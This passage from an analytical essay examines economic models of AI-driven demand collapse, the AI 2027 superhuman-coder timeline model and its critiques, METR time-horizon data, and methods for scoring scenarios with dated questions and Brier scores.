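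His argument about k is that profits do not vanish. Owners spend less of each dollar than workers do, but they still spend some, invest some and pay tax on it. He adds that every dollar of measured output is also a dollar that somebody spent, on consumption, investment, government services or exports, so output cannot keep rising while total demand collapses. This is a problem for what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, because if the data centre in North Dakota adds to GDP, someone is paying for what it produces.

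But the accounting rule doesn't rule out a slump. Output can fall to match demand, as it does in ordinary recessions, and real GDP in the memo shrinks from early 2027. Flight also lists near-total replacement of labour among the conditions for a sustained fall in demand, which is too strict. On the arithmetic above, a modest first wave and a k of 0.8 would do a lot of damage.

Krugman argues that if AI makes some industries much more productive, their prices fall, and everyone else has more to spend on other things. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a crisis, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. He allows that if the people and firms that lose from AI have large debts, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he sees no evidence for that.

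That exception covers roughly the second half of the memo, with its software loans and mortgages, so he disagrees with Citrini less than he suggests. He also misdescribes the memo when he says it does not stress the replacement of workers, since layoffs drive the whole loop. But Citrini has no good answer on prices. It describes agents driving down the cost of deliveries, insurance, travel and estate agents' fees, but hardly considers what households do with the money they save.

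### Stagnant wages and the layoff trap

The most interesting defence of the memo draws on economic history. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the "Engels' pause" with the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, who had criticised the memo. The economist Robert Allen coined the term for a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per head rose but wages stagnated. Allen told Armstrong he thinks Britain and the United States have been in another pause since the early 1970s.

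This means we can't assume that workers will soon share in the gains from new technology. But British output per head kept growing during the original pause, and the American economy has grown a great deal since 1970. Wages can lag behind output for decades without demand collapsing, so the Engels' pause is evidence for the inequality in Citrini's scenario but against the slump.

A different objection to the memo is that companies would see the danger and stop. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show why they might not. In their model, a number of identical firms, N, each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm an amount s, but the worker it displaces then spends ℓ less on the industry's products. That loss is spread across all the firms, so the one that did the automating bears only ℓ/N of it. Automation also gets harder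 as it goes on, at a rate f. Each firm then automates a share

(s − ℓ/N) ÷ f,

although all of them would make more profit if they each stopped at (s − ℓ) ÷ f.

Suppose a worker costs $100 and the AI $30, so s is $70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of the income they lose, so the industry's lost sales, ℓ, are $35. If there are ten firms, each bears only $3.50 of that loss, so it gains $66.50 from the first task it automates, while the ten firms together gain only $35. The firms therefore automate 1.9 times as much as would be best for them as a group, even though they all know what will happen. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on each automated task would fix this, while a universal basic income or a tax on profits would leave the incentive unchanged.

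Their result explains why no firm holds back on automation, but the basic model contains no spiral. Layoffs at rival firms reduce a firm's revenue by the same amount whatever it does, so they don't change how much it chooses to automate. Layoffs therefore don't trigger the further automation that would lift k to 1. Production doesn't fall either, because each firm's output is fixed and all of it sells, at a lower price. The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, which enlarges the loss, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that firms still automate too much when that assumption is relaxed.

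### Chen's version of the loop

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, does model a spiral. Xupeng Chen, of New York University's electrical and computer engineering department, uses much of the memo's vocabulary, including "Ghost GDP", and calls the result a stress test and not a forecast. The central equation describes how labour's share of national income changes over time:

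change in labour's share = − replacement by AI − β × margin pressure + new tasks.

Replacement depends on how fast AI improves and how widely firms adopt it. Margin pressure is the gap between the demand firms expected and the demand they got, and β measures how strongly they automate in response. New tasks are jobs that AI creates, such as checking its work, along with whole new industries.

The equation allows three outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than AI replaces old ones, labour's share holds steady or rises. If replacement is somewhat faster, the share falls and then settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a threshold rate, the loop drives the share to zero unless the government steps in. The Citrini memo describes only the third outcome, and the model improves on it by including all three and stating the condition for moving between them.

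Chen's model defines margin pressure as the gap between expected and actual results, so firms that learned to expect falling demand would feel none. The loop therefore continues only while firms keep being surprised, a condition that is easy to miss in the memo. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume instead that firms foresee everything, and their model produces no loop.

Chen sets labour's initial share at 56 per cent, β at 0.30 and the growth of AI capability at 5, 20 or 40 per cent a year. These rates are supposed to cover the range that METR has measured. But METR measures the length of task that AI can complete, which has grown far faster than 40 per cent a year, and Chen does not explain how to convert growth in task length into growth in capability. Over ten years with no policy response, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent in the 20 per cent case and by 15 to 30 per cent in the 40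 per cent case. By comparison, consumption fell by 5 per cent in the recession of 2007–09.

Several of the model's assumptions make a crisis more likely, and Chen is open about most of them. The form of the equations limits owners to spending 15 cents of each extra dollar, although the estimates Chen cites are 30 to 40 cents. In the model, falling prices do not make up for falling pay. Top earners, who do 59 per cent of the spending in the central case, cut their spending in line with their income, whereas the Citrini memo has them living on savings for two or three quarters. They also own most American shares, so profits would replace some of their lost wages.

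The assumption about adoption matters at least as much and gets less attention. Chen uses an S-shaped curve with a speed of 2.0. If time is in years, as it is elsewhere in the paper, firms go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual adoption in

ln(81) ÷ 2.0 ≈ 2.2 years.

Electricity took far longer than that. Spreading adoption over fifteen years would mean a speed of about 0.3.

To model the financial half of the story, Chen takes a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments. The formula puts their chance of default at 2.1 per cent a year, rising to 18 per cent if they permanently lose a fifth of their income and 40 per cent if they lose three tenths. This is the case Krugman allowed for, and it shows how quickly default risk could rise among borrowers who looked safe, but not how many of them would lose a fifth of their income. Chen adds that a wider crisis would also require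 the income losses to last, to hit many similar borrowers at once, and to come when they could not renegotiate their loans.

### The wage evidence

Chen looks for early signs of the loop in American wages, using 22 broad groups of occupations. A one-point increase in an AI exposure score was associated with 6.5 percentage points less wage growth between 2019 and 2023. Chen argues that this moves the displacement mechanism from "speculative" towards "directionally supported".

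The paper's own check suggests otherwise. Wages in the same occupations were already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, by 3.9 points for each point of exposure. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.14, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in seven if there were no real difference. Chen suggests that the earlier gap arose partly because well-paid occupations tend to get smaller percentage rises. The later period also includes the whole pandemic and little more than a year of ChatGPT at most. Employment did not grow more slowly in the exposed occupations. With 22 data points, this is very weak evidence, and it provides no information about β because it doesn't measure how firms respond to lost sales.

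### Checking the algebra

The main text also contains what look like two mistakes. One is in the proof that separates a stable economy from an explosive one. It relies on an eigenvalue, which here is the rate at which a small disturbance grows or dies away. A negative value means that it dies away. Chen gives

eigenvalue = −(d × f′ − ρ′ + β × c̄),

where d is the share of possible automation that firms have adopted, f′ is how strongly replacement responds to AI progress, ρ′ is how strongly new tasks respond to it, and c̄ is the share of wages that workers spend. Chen then says that the economy is stable when d × f′ is not too large. But a larger d × f′ makes this expression more negative, and so more stable. The feedback term, β × c̄, has the same problem. It ought to make the economy less stable, since a lower labour share means less demand, more pressure on margins and more automation.

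With the paper's values, the eigenvalue is about −(0.12 − 0.00 + 0.26), or −0.37, however fast AI improves, so the formula, read literally, has no explosive case. Chen says the threshold comes from setting the eigenvalue to zero, but it cannot be zero with these values.

The other problem is the threshold itself. Leaving out new tasks, the formula is

threshold = (1 − β × c̄) ÷ (β × c̄) × f′ = 0.745 ÷ 0.255 × 0.15 ≈ 0.44.

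Including new tasks at their starting rate raises the threshold to 0.45 or 0.46. Chen presents AI growth of 0.40 as the explosive case, but this is below the threshold. The 0.20 case is less than half the threshold, yet Chen writes in one passage that labour's share would collapse towards zero in that case without government action, and in another that it would fall by 20 to 40 per cent.

Chen refers readers to an online appendix for the full derivation, and a different sign or definition there might fix the proof. The simulations may also be valid, since they can calculate labour's share year by year without using the threshold. But the formula and values printed in the paper do not support its labels, so they do not justify quoting 0.40 as a tipping point.

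The formula is also very sensitive to β. The threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.20 as β rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Chen chose 0.30 to match the speed at which labour's share fell in past episodes of automation. Those falls had other causes too, including globalisation, and a value that fits them may not describe how firms will use AI agents.

### The 14 per cent

Chen also ran the model 2,000 times, drawing all the parameters at random each time. In the median run, new tasks absorb the workers that AI displaces and there is no crisis. In about 14 per cent of runs, demand falls short by more than 30 per cent. Chen compares that 14 per cent with the chance of a major financial crisis in any given decade.

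The share of runs that produce an outcome depends on the parameter ranges someone chooses for the model, so it is not the probability of that outcome. In an invented model, for example, a crisis occurs whenever AI capability grows by more than 35 per cent a year. If the computer draws growth rates evenly from 5 to 40 per cent, 14 per cent of runs end in crisis. Raising the top of the range to 60 per cent increases that share to 45 per cent, and lowering it to 35 per cent reduces it to zero, although the modelled economy is the same.

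The 14 per cent figure describes only the model and its ranges. With 2,000 runs, that description is already accurate to within about 1.5 points, and more runs would not make it a forecast. Every run uses the same equations, so the figure leaves out the possibility that the equations are wrong. To turn it into a forecast, Chen would have to defend each range as a fair statement of what is likely, then allow for errors in the model itself. The label "stress test" is supposed to stop officials from misreading the figure as a one-in-seven chance of disaster.

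Writing the memo as equations is still useful because it turns an argument about whether AI will wreck the economy into one about a few quantities. The least known of these is how much faster a company automates when its sales fall. A statistics office could measure this by finding companies that lost sales for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new tariff on their exports, and comparing their AI spending and staff numbers over the next two years with those of similar companies that kept their customers. If the companies that lost sales bought no more AI than the others, the memo's loop would lack its most important link, in which falling sales lead companies to automate faster.

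## Testing the timeline model behind AI 2027

Chen had to build a model for the Citrini memo after the memo came out. *AI 2027* came with its own models, and its makers published the code for the model that estimates when a superhuman coder will exist, so outsiders could trace the date back to its inputs. By June 2025, one of them had found serious faults in the model.

### From task lengths to a date

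The model starts from measurements by METR, whose researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They have AI systems try the same tasks and fit a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded four times out of five on tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

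Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. They defined this as a system that a company could run with 5 per cent of its compute, at thirty copies per research engineer, with each copy finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. Lifland thought this required a horizon of six months on real work. He raised that to ten years on METR's tasks to account for how those tasks differ from real work and for which people METR chose to time. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

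The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. The two forecasters settled on 4.5 months for the next doubling. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that every later doubling would take as long, a 45 per cent chance that each would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, and a 10 per cent chance that doublings would get slower. They then added about four months for the work of making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than the ones they release.

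Finally, the model accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Half of all progress in the model comes from better algorithms and half from extra compute. AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, by a factor of 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's estimate, 8.5 once the superhuman coder exists.

A reader can check the result by hand. With Lifland's central values, and with each doubling of the horizon taking less time than the last, it takes 37 months of progress at the 2024 pace for the horizon to reach ten years. The work on speed and cost raises that to 41 months. The research speed-up shortens the 41 months to about 21, and the companies' head start reduces that to 20. Counting from April 2025, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2026, a month before the simulation's own date of January 2027. If every doubling takes the same time, the simulation's date is September 2028.

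A more complicated version of the model first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling huge codebases or working without ready-made tests. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress, while those from forecasters at the firm FutureSearch add up to 74.6 months for the same list. FutureSearch's median date for the superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic, so changing the forecaster could move the date by five years.

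*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that such lists of gaps have a poor record, because people find new gaps once the old ones close. Lifland and Jurkovic did include an entry for unknown gaps, which Lifland put at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at 14.7.

A separate takeoff model covers the period after the superhuman coder arrives. For each later milestone, the team estimated how long human researchers would take to reach it without AI, then shortened that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the research. In the model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 70 per cent as long as the one before. Without this kind of acceleration, the scenario could not get from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence that December.

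### Which inputs move the date

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, all future doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in January 2029, whatever its starting length and even without any speed-up from AI research. The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. At 2,000 working hours a year, growing from 15 minutes to ten years takes 16.3 doublings, or 36.9 months.

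Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 3.75 adds two doublings. These come at the end, when doublings are shortest, so they delay arrival by only 1.5 months, or less than a month once the research speed-up is included. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same cut would add nine months without the speed-up and nearly five with it.

The table changes one input at a time, mostly to the ends of Lifland's 80 per cent ranges. The values of 5 and 15 per cent are illustrative. All the figures leave out the research speed-up.

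| Change | Months until the required horizon |
|---|---|
| None (Lifland's central values, shrinking doublings) | 36.9 |
| Starting horizon cut to a quarter | 38.5 |
| Required horizon of one month | 28.3 |
| Required horizon of 1,200 years | 41.1 |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 20.5 |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 73.8 |
| Each doubling 5 per cent shorter than the last | 51.0 |
| Each doubling 15 per cent shorter than the last | 27.9 |
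| Doublings stay the same length | 73.3 |

Raising the required horizon from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400, delays the date by only 13 months. Lifland raises it from six months to ten years to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work, which adds less than five months. If every doubling took the same time, this would add more than 19 months. On this curve, the ten-year figure has little effect on the date, though it may look very cautious to someone who worries that METR's tasks are too easy.

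The date depends mainly on how long the first doubling takes and how much shorter each later one is. METR's data provide some basis for estimating the length of the first doubling. Lifland and Jurkovic gave reasons why doublings might get shorter, but hardly any for choosing a 10 per cent reduction over 5 or 15.

### titotal's critique and the replies

A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. The fullest answer is the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December.

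titotal's main target was the curve. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and titotal fitted two of them to METR's data about equally well. By 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible argument behind it, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never.

The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, but now thinks the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the last deserved a probability above 45 per cent. It argues that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. It also argues that very long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one task to another.

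If such an AI is possible, the first argument implies that the curve probably has to bend upwards eventually, but not that it will within the next few years. Lifland also checked the 10 per cent against his own experience of coding. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks suggested that each doubling is about 7 per cent shorter than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30 per cent. He concluded that the curve bends too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but kept it because he found no better curve that was as simple.

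titotal's second point was the insensitivity to the starting horizon. The date would hardly change if AI systems could manage only tasks lasting billionths of a second. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because a less capable AI would be further back on the same curve. On that view, cutting the horizon to a quarter adds two earlier doublings of 5.6 and 5.0 months, and so delays the date by 10.6 months.

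This is a good answer if AI systems are really less capable than the model supposes, but not if METR's tasks overstate the systems' ability on real work by a factor of four at every date. The measured doubling time would then still be 4.5 months, and the correction would still move the date by only 1.5 months.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that a few years earlier AI had been slowing research down, and the curve with shrinking doublings missed METR's older measurements. The team traced most of this to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by 3.06, when Lifland had meant 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later. It also made the curve with shrinking doublings fit the past well, which the AI Futures Project puts down largely to luck, and made the one with constant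 doublings fit the earliest points worse.

The team says tests against past data deserve limited weight because METR has so few data points. That is reasonable, but this test exposed a nine-month error, and the team admits it would have caught the bug if it had run the test before publication.

The graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed the horizon climbing to several years by March 2027, did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling took 15 per cent less time than the one before, whereas the model used 10 per cent. Because of a bug, the line did not match the caption either. The AI Futures Project apologised, but argued that the mistake had understated its case. The line rose faster through 2025 than the model's central path, so new AI systems that only kept up with the line were ahead of the model. This is correct, but when Kokotajlo and Alexander publicly compared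 new results with the graph, their readers could not have known that its curve was different from the model's.

A smaller complaint was that the write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen. The team replied that it had listed those dates, though not clearly enough, and basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose.

Another outsider, Peter Johnson, found further errors, and he and titotal received $500 each. After all these corrections and a few small ones by the team, the horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's inputs. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. The AI Futures Project considers revisions of this size normal in a young field, and 30 per cent is still a high probability for something so consequential.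 But the corrections alone meant that the model no longer supported the claim that a superhuman coder was more likely than not by the end of 2027.

### The replacement model and the updates of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both the timeline model and the takeoff model at the end of December. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which could do the work of a company's entire coding staff. It then tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally how fast AI improves itself once it can do all the research.

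With Lifland's central inputs, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years come from a smaller speed-up before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old model left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year, and the need for compute to run experiments accounts for about another. Changes to other inputs make up the rest. The AI Futures Project says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

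The new model also makes a sudden takeoff less likely. If only research taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 per cent longer than the last in the central case, whereas in the old model it would take 30 per cent less time. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gives a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year.

The new model still assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, with a central estimate of 8 per cent less. With Kokotajlo's inputs, making the doubling time constant delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034, although a constant doubling time of four months would bring it back to 2030. The assumption titotal criticised can therefore still move the date by about as much as all of December's changes combined.

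Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They had concluded from newly tested AI systems and a revised METR series that the horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, the figure in the original model. In August, the project added methods based on how much AI speeds up coding and on AI companies' revenue, which barely changed its dates but left it somewhat more confident in them.

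### Where METR's measurements give out

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected recent values downward by up to 20 per cent, about a third of one doubling, which is too little to explain the faster pace.

Other readings of the data agree. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months in 2025, followed by a big jump in early 2026, though it calls the measurement of that jump unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that a forecast made a month earlier was too low. That forecast relied mainly on the slower trend and put the 50 per cent horizon at 24 hours by the end of 2026.

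The data are much weaker evidence that doublings keep getting shorter. Four doublings take 18 months if each takes 4.5 months, and 15.5 months if each is 10 per cent shorter than the last. Measurement error could easily hide that difference. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards a different explanation of the speed-up, that companies had greatly expanded one kind of training from 2024 and would soon be unable to keep expanding it so fast. He pointed out that progress had also sped up on benchmarks where nobody expects doublings to keep getting shorter.

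A calculation in a footnote to the reply to titotal shows how little one can conclude from two data points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, and GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had a horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from Claude's release in February, the doubling time is about seven months. Counting from 1 April, the start of the simulation, the footnote gives about four months, but it treats the gap as 3.2 months. The gap is 4.2 months, which makes the doubling time 5.3 months.

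In May 2026, METR reported a 50 per cent horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At the end of 2025, its longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so few were hard enough to tell the best systems apart. From 16 hours, it takes four more doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months and ten to reach Lifland's threshold of ten years. The real distance is greater, because both thresholds require 80 per cent success and horizons at that rate are shorter. The curves diverge most over this range, where METR can't yet tell which is right.

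Kokotajlo had worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs so much more. He also noted other weaknesses. The people METR timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and the way METR fits its curve can give an AI a shorter horizon when it gets better at some tasks.

A simple extrapolation is still a useful check on the more complicated models. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader extended the 80 per cent trend with a doubling time of 125 days and reached a one-month horizon in February 2029. The extrapolation doesn't assume that doubling times will shrink or that AI research will provide a speed-up, but it does assume that the recent pace will last three more years.

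### A bad model can give a good date

titotal showed that the model gave poor support for 2027, which is different from showing that 2027 was wrong. If coding is fully automated in 2028, the median that Kokotajlo held when *AI 2027* came out will look good, but the code will still have contained a nine-month bug, and nobody will have shown that 10 per cent was the right rate.

If no superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027, that would be equally poor evidence of bad modelling, because the horizon model gave that outcome a 45 per cent chance even before the corrections.

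Someone who expected 2027 only because of the model should have moved to later dates when its faults became known. Someone who expected it because of conversations with AI researchers, or a plain reading of METR's trend, had less reason to change their mind. Because titotal declined to offer any date, an official who had always expected the 2040s gained no new evidence for that view.

### Questions for any model attached to a story

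A reader should first find out which input affects the date most by changing the inputs one at a time, as in the table. Sometimes this takes only a calculator. If the date depends mainly on a number that somebody chose by intuition, the date deserves about as much trust as that person's intuition.

Rerunning the model's code with the same inputs shows only that the code works, and changing the inputs can leave deeper faults hidden. In *The practical value of flawed models*, an outsider describes distrusting the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last and setting its probability close to zero, but missing many of the problems titotal later found. Rebuilding the model from its written description is a better test, because the results will differ if the code does something the description leaves out. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the newer model,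 according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

A good fit to data the model was not built on is much stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data that supplied its inputs. Its makers can withhold the latest measurements, fit the model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the withheld ones. They can also run it backwards, as titotal did.

The next step is to check whether the story follows the model's median or its tail. With Lifland's inputs, the two original versions of the model had medians of August 2027 and December 2028, both later than the story's date of March 2027. Corrections to the model put that date even further into the early tail. The team developed the story and the model together and used the model mainly as a check, so the story's date was not simply the model's output.

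Last, someone other than its makers should have tried to find where the model fails. Sarma and colleagues recommend that influential AI forecasting models face the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models and economic projections receive. Reviewers would challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. Sarma and colleagues want several institutions to do this, so that the scrutiny does not depend on any one, and want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The AI Futures Project is not an AI company, and it paid people to find its mistakes, which few forecasters do. But it decided for itself which of titotal's criticisms to accept.

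## Turning a scenario into dated questions and scoring it

Before comparing a scenario with events, a reader has to decide which events would count for it and which against. Authors rarely do this, and when the scenario is a prose story, it is easy to decide afterwards that a near miss was close enough. A reader can avoid this by turning the story into questions that strangers would all answer the same way.

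### Writing the questions

The most useful claims are those on which the scenario and a plausible rival disagree. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a list posted as a challenge to *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. *AI 2027* has AI speeding up research more than fiftyfold by then. But no statistics office measures the speed of research inside AI companies, and "meaningfully" is open to dispute. Benchmark scores are easy to look up, but people who otherwise disagree often expect similar scores. A reader may have to settle for a compromise, such as a randomised trial of how much AI tools speed up programmers.

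Each question then needs a date, a data source and a resolution rule, which states exactly what would make the answer yes. The rule has to specify which release of the data to use, because figures get revised. *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the first official estimate of jobs added by American employers in October 2026 was 165,000, and the next was 144,000. The answer to "Did employers add more than 150,000 jobs in October?" was therefore yes in November and no in December. The rule should also cover changes of method, such as METR's new set of tasks.

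Finally, before the answer to each question is known, the reader writes down three probabilities for it: the one the story implies, the one the rival implies, and their own.

### The Citrini memo in autumn 2026

Several claims in the Citrini memo, whose fictional letter is titled *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), were due by early December 2026. Readers can check these claims to see whether events are following the story, but nobody can use them to score the memo's authors as forecasters.

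| Claim in the memo | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings below 5.5 million in October 2026, down 15 per cent in a year | 7.7 million, up about 8 per cent | Miss |
| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About 0.9 | Miss |
| ServiceNow's shares fall 18 per cent after its third-quarter results | Down 18 per cent that evening, about 27 per cent by the next close | Hit, if any large fall counts |
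| The S&P 500 "flirted with 8000" by October | 7,693 on 29 October | Depends on "flirted" |
| Unemployment of 10.2 per cent in June 2028 | 4.0 per cent in November 2026 | Not due |

The memo was most clearly wrong about job openings. They were at their highest since May 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026), and had risen by 569,000 in a year, according to EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). The memo's 15 per cent fall to 5.5 million also implies about 6.5 million openings a year earlier, but the official figure for October 2025 is now about 7.2 million. Openings could have fallen by 15 per cent and still been above 6 million, so anyone writing the question would have had to choose one of the two conditions.

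The layoff rate in the information sector, which includes software publishers, fits the memo better. It rose to 2.7 per cent in the same official release, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). But finance and insurance companies had 162,000 more openings than a month before, and in the memo, finance is one of the industries where job postings collapse at the end of the year.

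ServiceNow published its results on 28 October, and its shares fell 18 per cent in after-hours trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026). That is exactly the figure in the memo. *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet* (Schneider, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they closed the next day down 26.95 per cent. The match is less striking than it looks, because large falls had become less unusual for the company. The shares had also lost about 18 per cent in one day in April, according to finanzen.at's *ServiceNow Stock Just Plunged More Than 20% in a Single Day* (2026).

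The cause matters more than the size of the fall. In the memo, ServiceNow's customers lay off staff and cancel their licences, and growth in the value of its new contracts slows from 23 to 14 per cent. In reality, ServiceNow (2026) reported subscription revenue up 21 per cent and raised its target for AI contracts. Asianet Newsable attributes the disappointing profit largely to the purchase of Armis, a cybersecurity firm. finanzen.at's *ServiceNow Guides to Slower Backlog Growth* (2026) points to slower expected growth in work already under contract. CNBC's explanation, as summarised in UA.News' *ServiceNow shares fall 24% after quarterly report* (2026), is closer to the memo's, since it says investors fear that AI will disrupt the business of renting out software. None of these accounts mentions cancelled licences. Subscription revenue is a different measure from the value of new contracts,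 so its growth does not settle the memo's claim about them. The memo also has ServiceNow cutting 15 per cent of its workforce. finanzen.at mentions higher severance costs, but these do not show a cut of that size.

Even a simple claim such as "ServiceNow missed its profit forecast" needs a resolution rule. The company earned an adjusted $1.00 per share. Asianet Newsable's data provider put analysts' forecast at $1.17, while UA.News put it at $1.02. Schneider and colleagues report a much larger miss, with earnings of $0.27 against a forecast of $1.02, apparently because they compare unadjusted earnings with a forecast of adjusted ones.

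The share index is harder to score, because readers can reasonably disagree about what counts as "flirting" with 8,000. The S&P 500 closed about 4 per cent below that level on 29 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026). The unemployment rate is not yet evidence either way, because in the memo the headline rate stays unremarkable through 2026. The actual rate fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent a year later, partly because the workforce shrank.

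### Chen's eleven tests

Chen's model of the memo comes with eleven predictions, each with an indicator, a data source and a condition that would prove it false. This is far more than most scenario authors provide, although none of the predictions has a probability.

The prediction about payments is among the best. Chen expects AI agents to route purchases around card networks, and would count the prediction as false if stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency) carry less than 5 per cent of card volume and card fees stay stable through 2028. "Stable" needs a number, but the rest is nearly ready to use. The prediction about software loans is similar. Chen would abandon it if defaults stay below their historical rate and the gap between public and private valuations stays within two percentage points through 2028.

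Other predictions could be true and false at once. Chen predicts that in occupations exposed to AI, unemployment will rise or wages will stagnate. The prediction fails if those occupations have faster wage growth or lower unemployment than others. If their wages stagnate while their unemployment stays lower than in other occupations, the prediction both comes true and fails. That is quite likely, because many exposed jobs are professional ones, where unemployment is normally low. A better question would be whether the unemployment rate in professional occupations, averaged over 2028, has risen since 2025 by at least one percentage point more than the rate in all other occupations.

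The mortgage test has a similar fault. The prediction fails if borrowers with high credit scores in technology cities miss payments no more often than the national average. Borrowers with high scores nearly always pay more reliably than the average borrower, so if "national average" includes everyone, the prediction could fail even in a severe slump. The comparison should be with borrowers elsewhere who have similar scores.

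Chen also predicts that the velocity of money, which is GDP divided by the money supply, will decline. But velocity declines whenever the money supply grows faster than GDP, which can happen without AI. So the prediction could come true and still be almost no evidence for the theory.

### The Brier score

Once a question has an answer, the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, gives the penalty for each forecast:

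penalty = (probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose that in February 2026 a believer in the Citrini memo and a sceptic had each given probabilities for three questions. The probabilities are invented, but the outcomes are real.

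| Question | Answer | Believer | Penalty | Sceptic | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings below 5.5 million in October? | No | 70% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| ServiceNow closes at least 15 per cent down after its third-quarter results? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| More layoffs in October than a year before? | No | 70% | 0.49 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.38 | | 0.30 |

The sceptic scores better across all three questions, but the believer would have won on the first two alone, by 0.33 to 0.41. Three questions are far too few to rank two forecasters, and both would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time.

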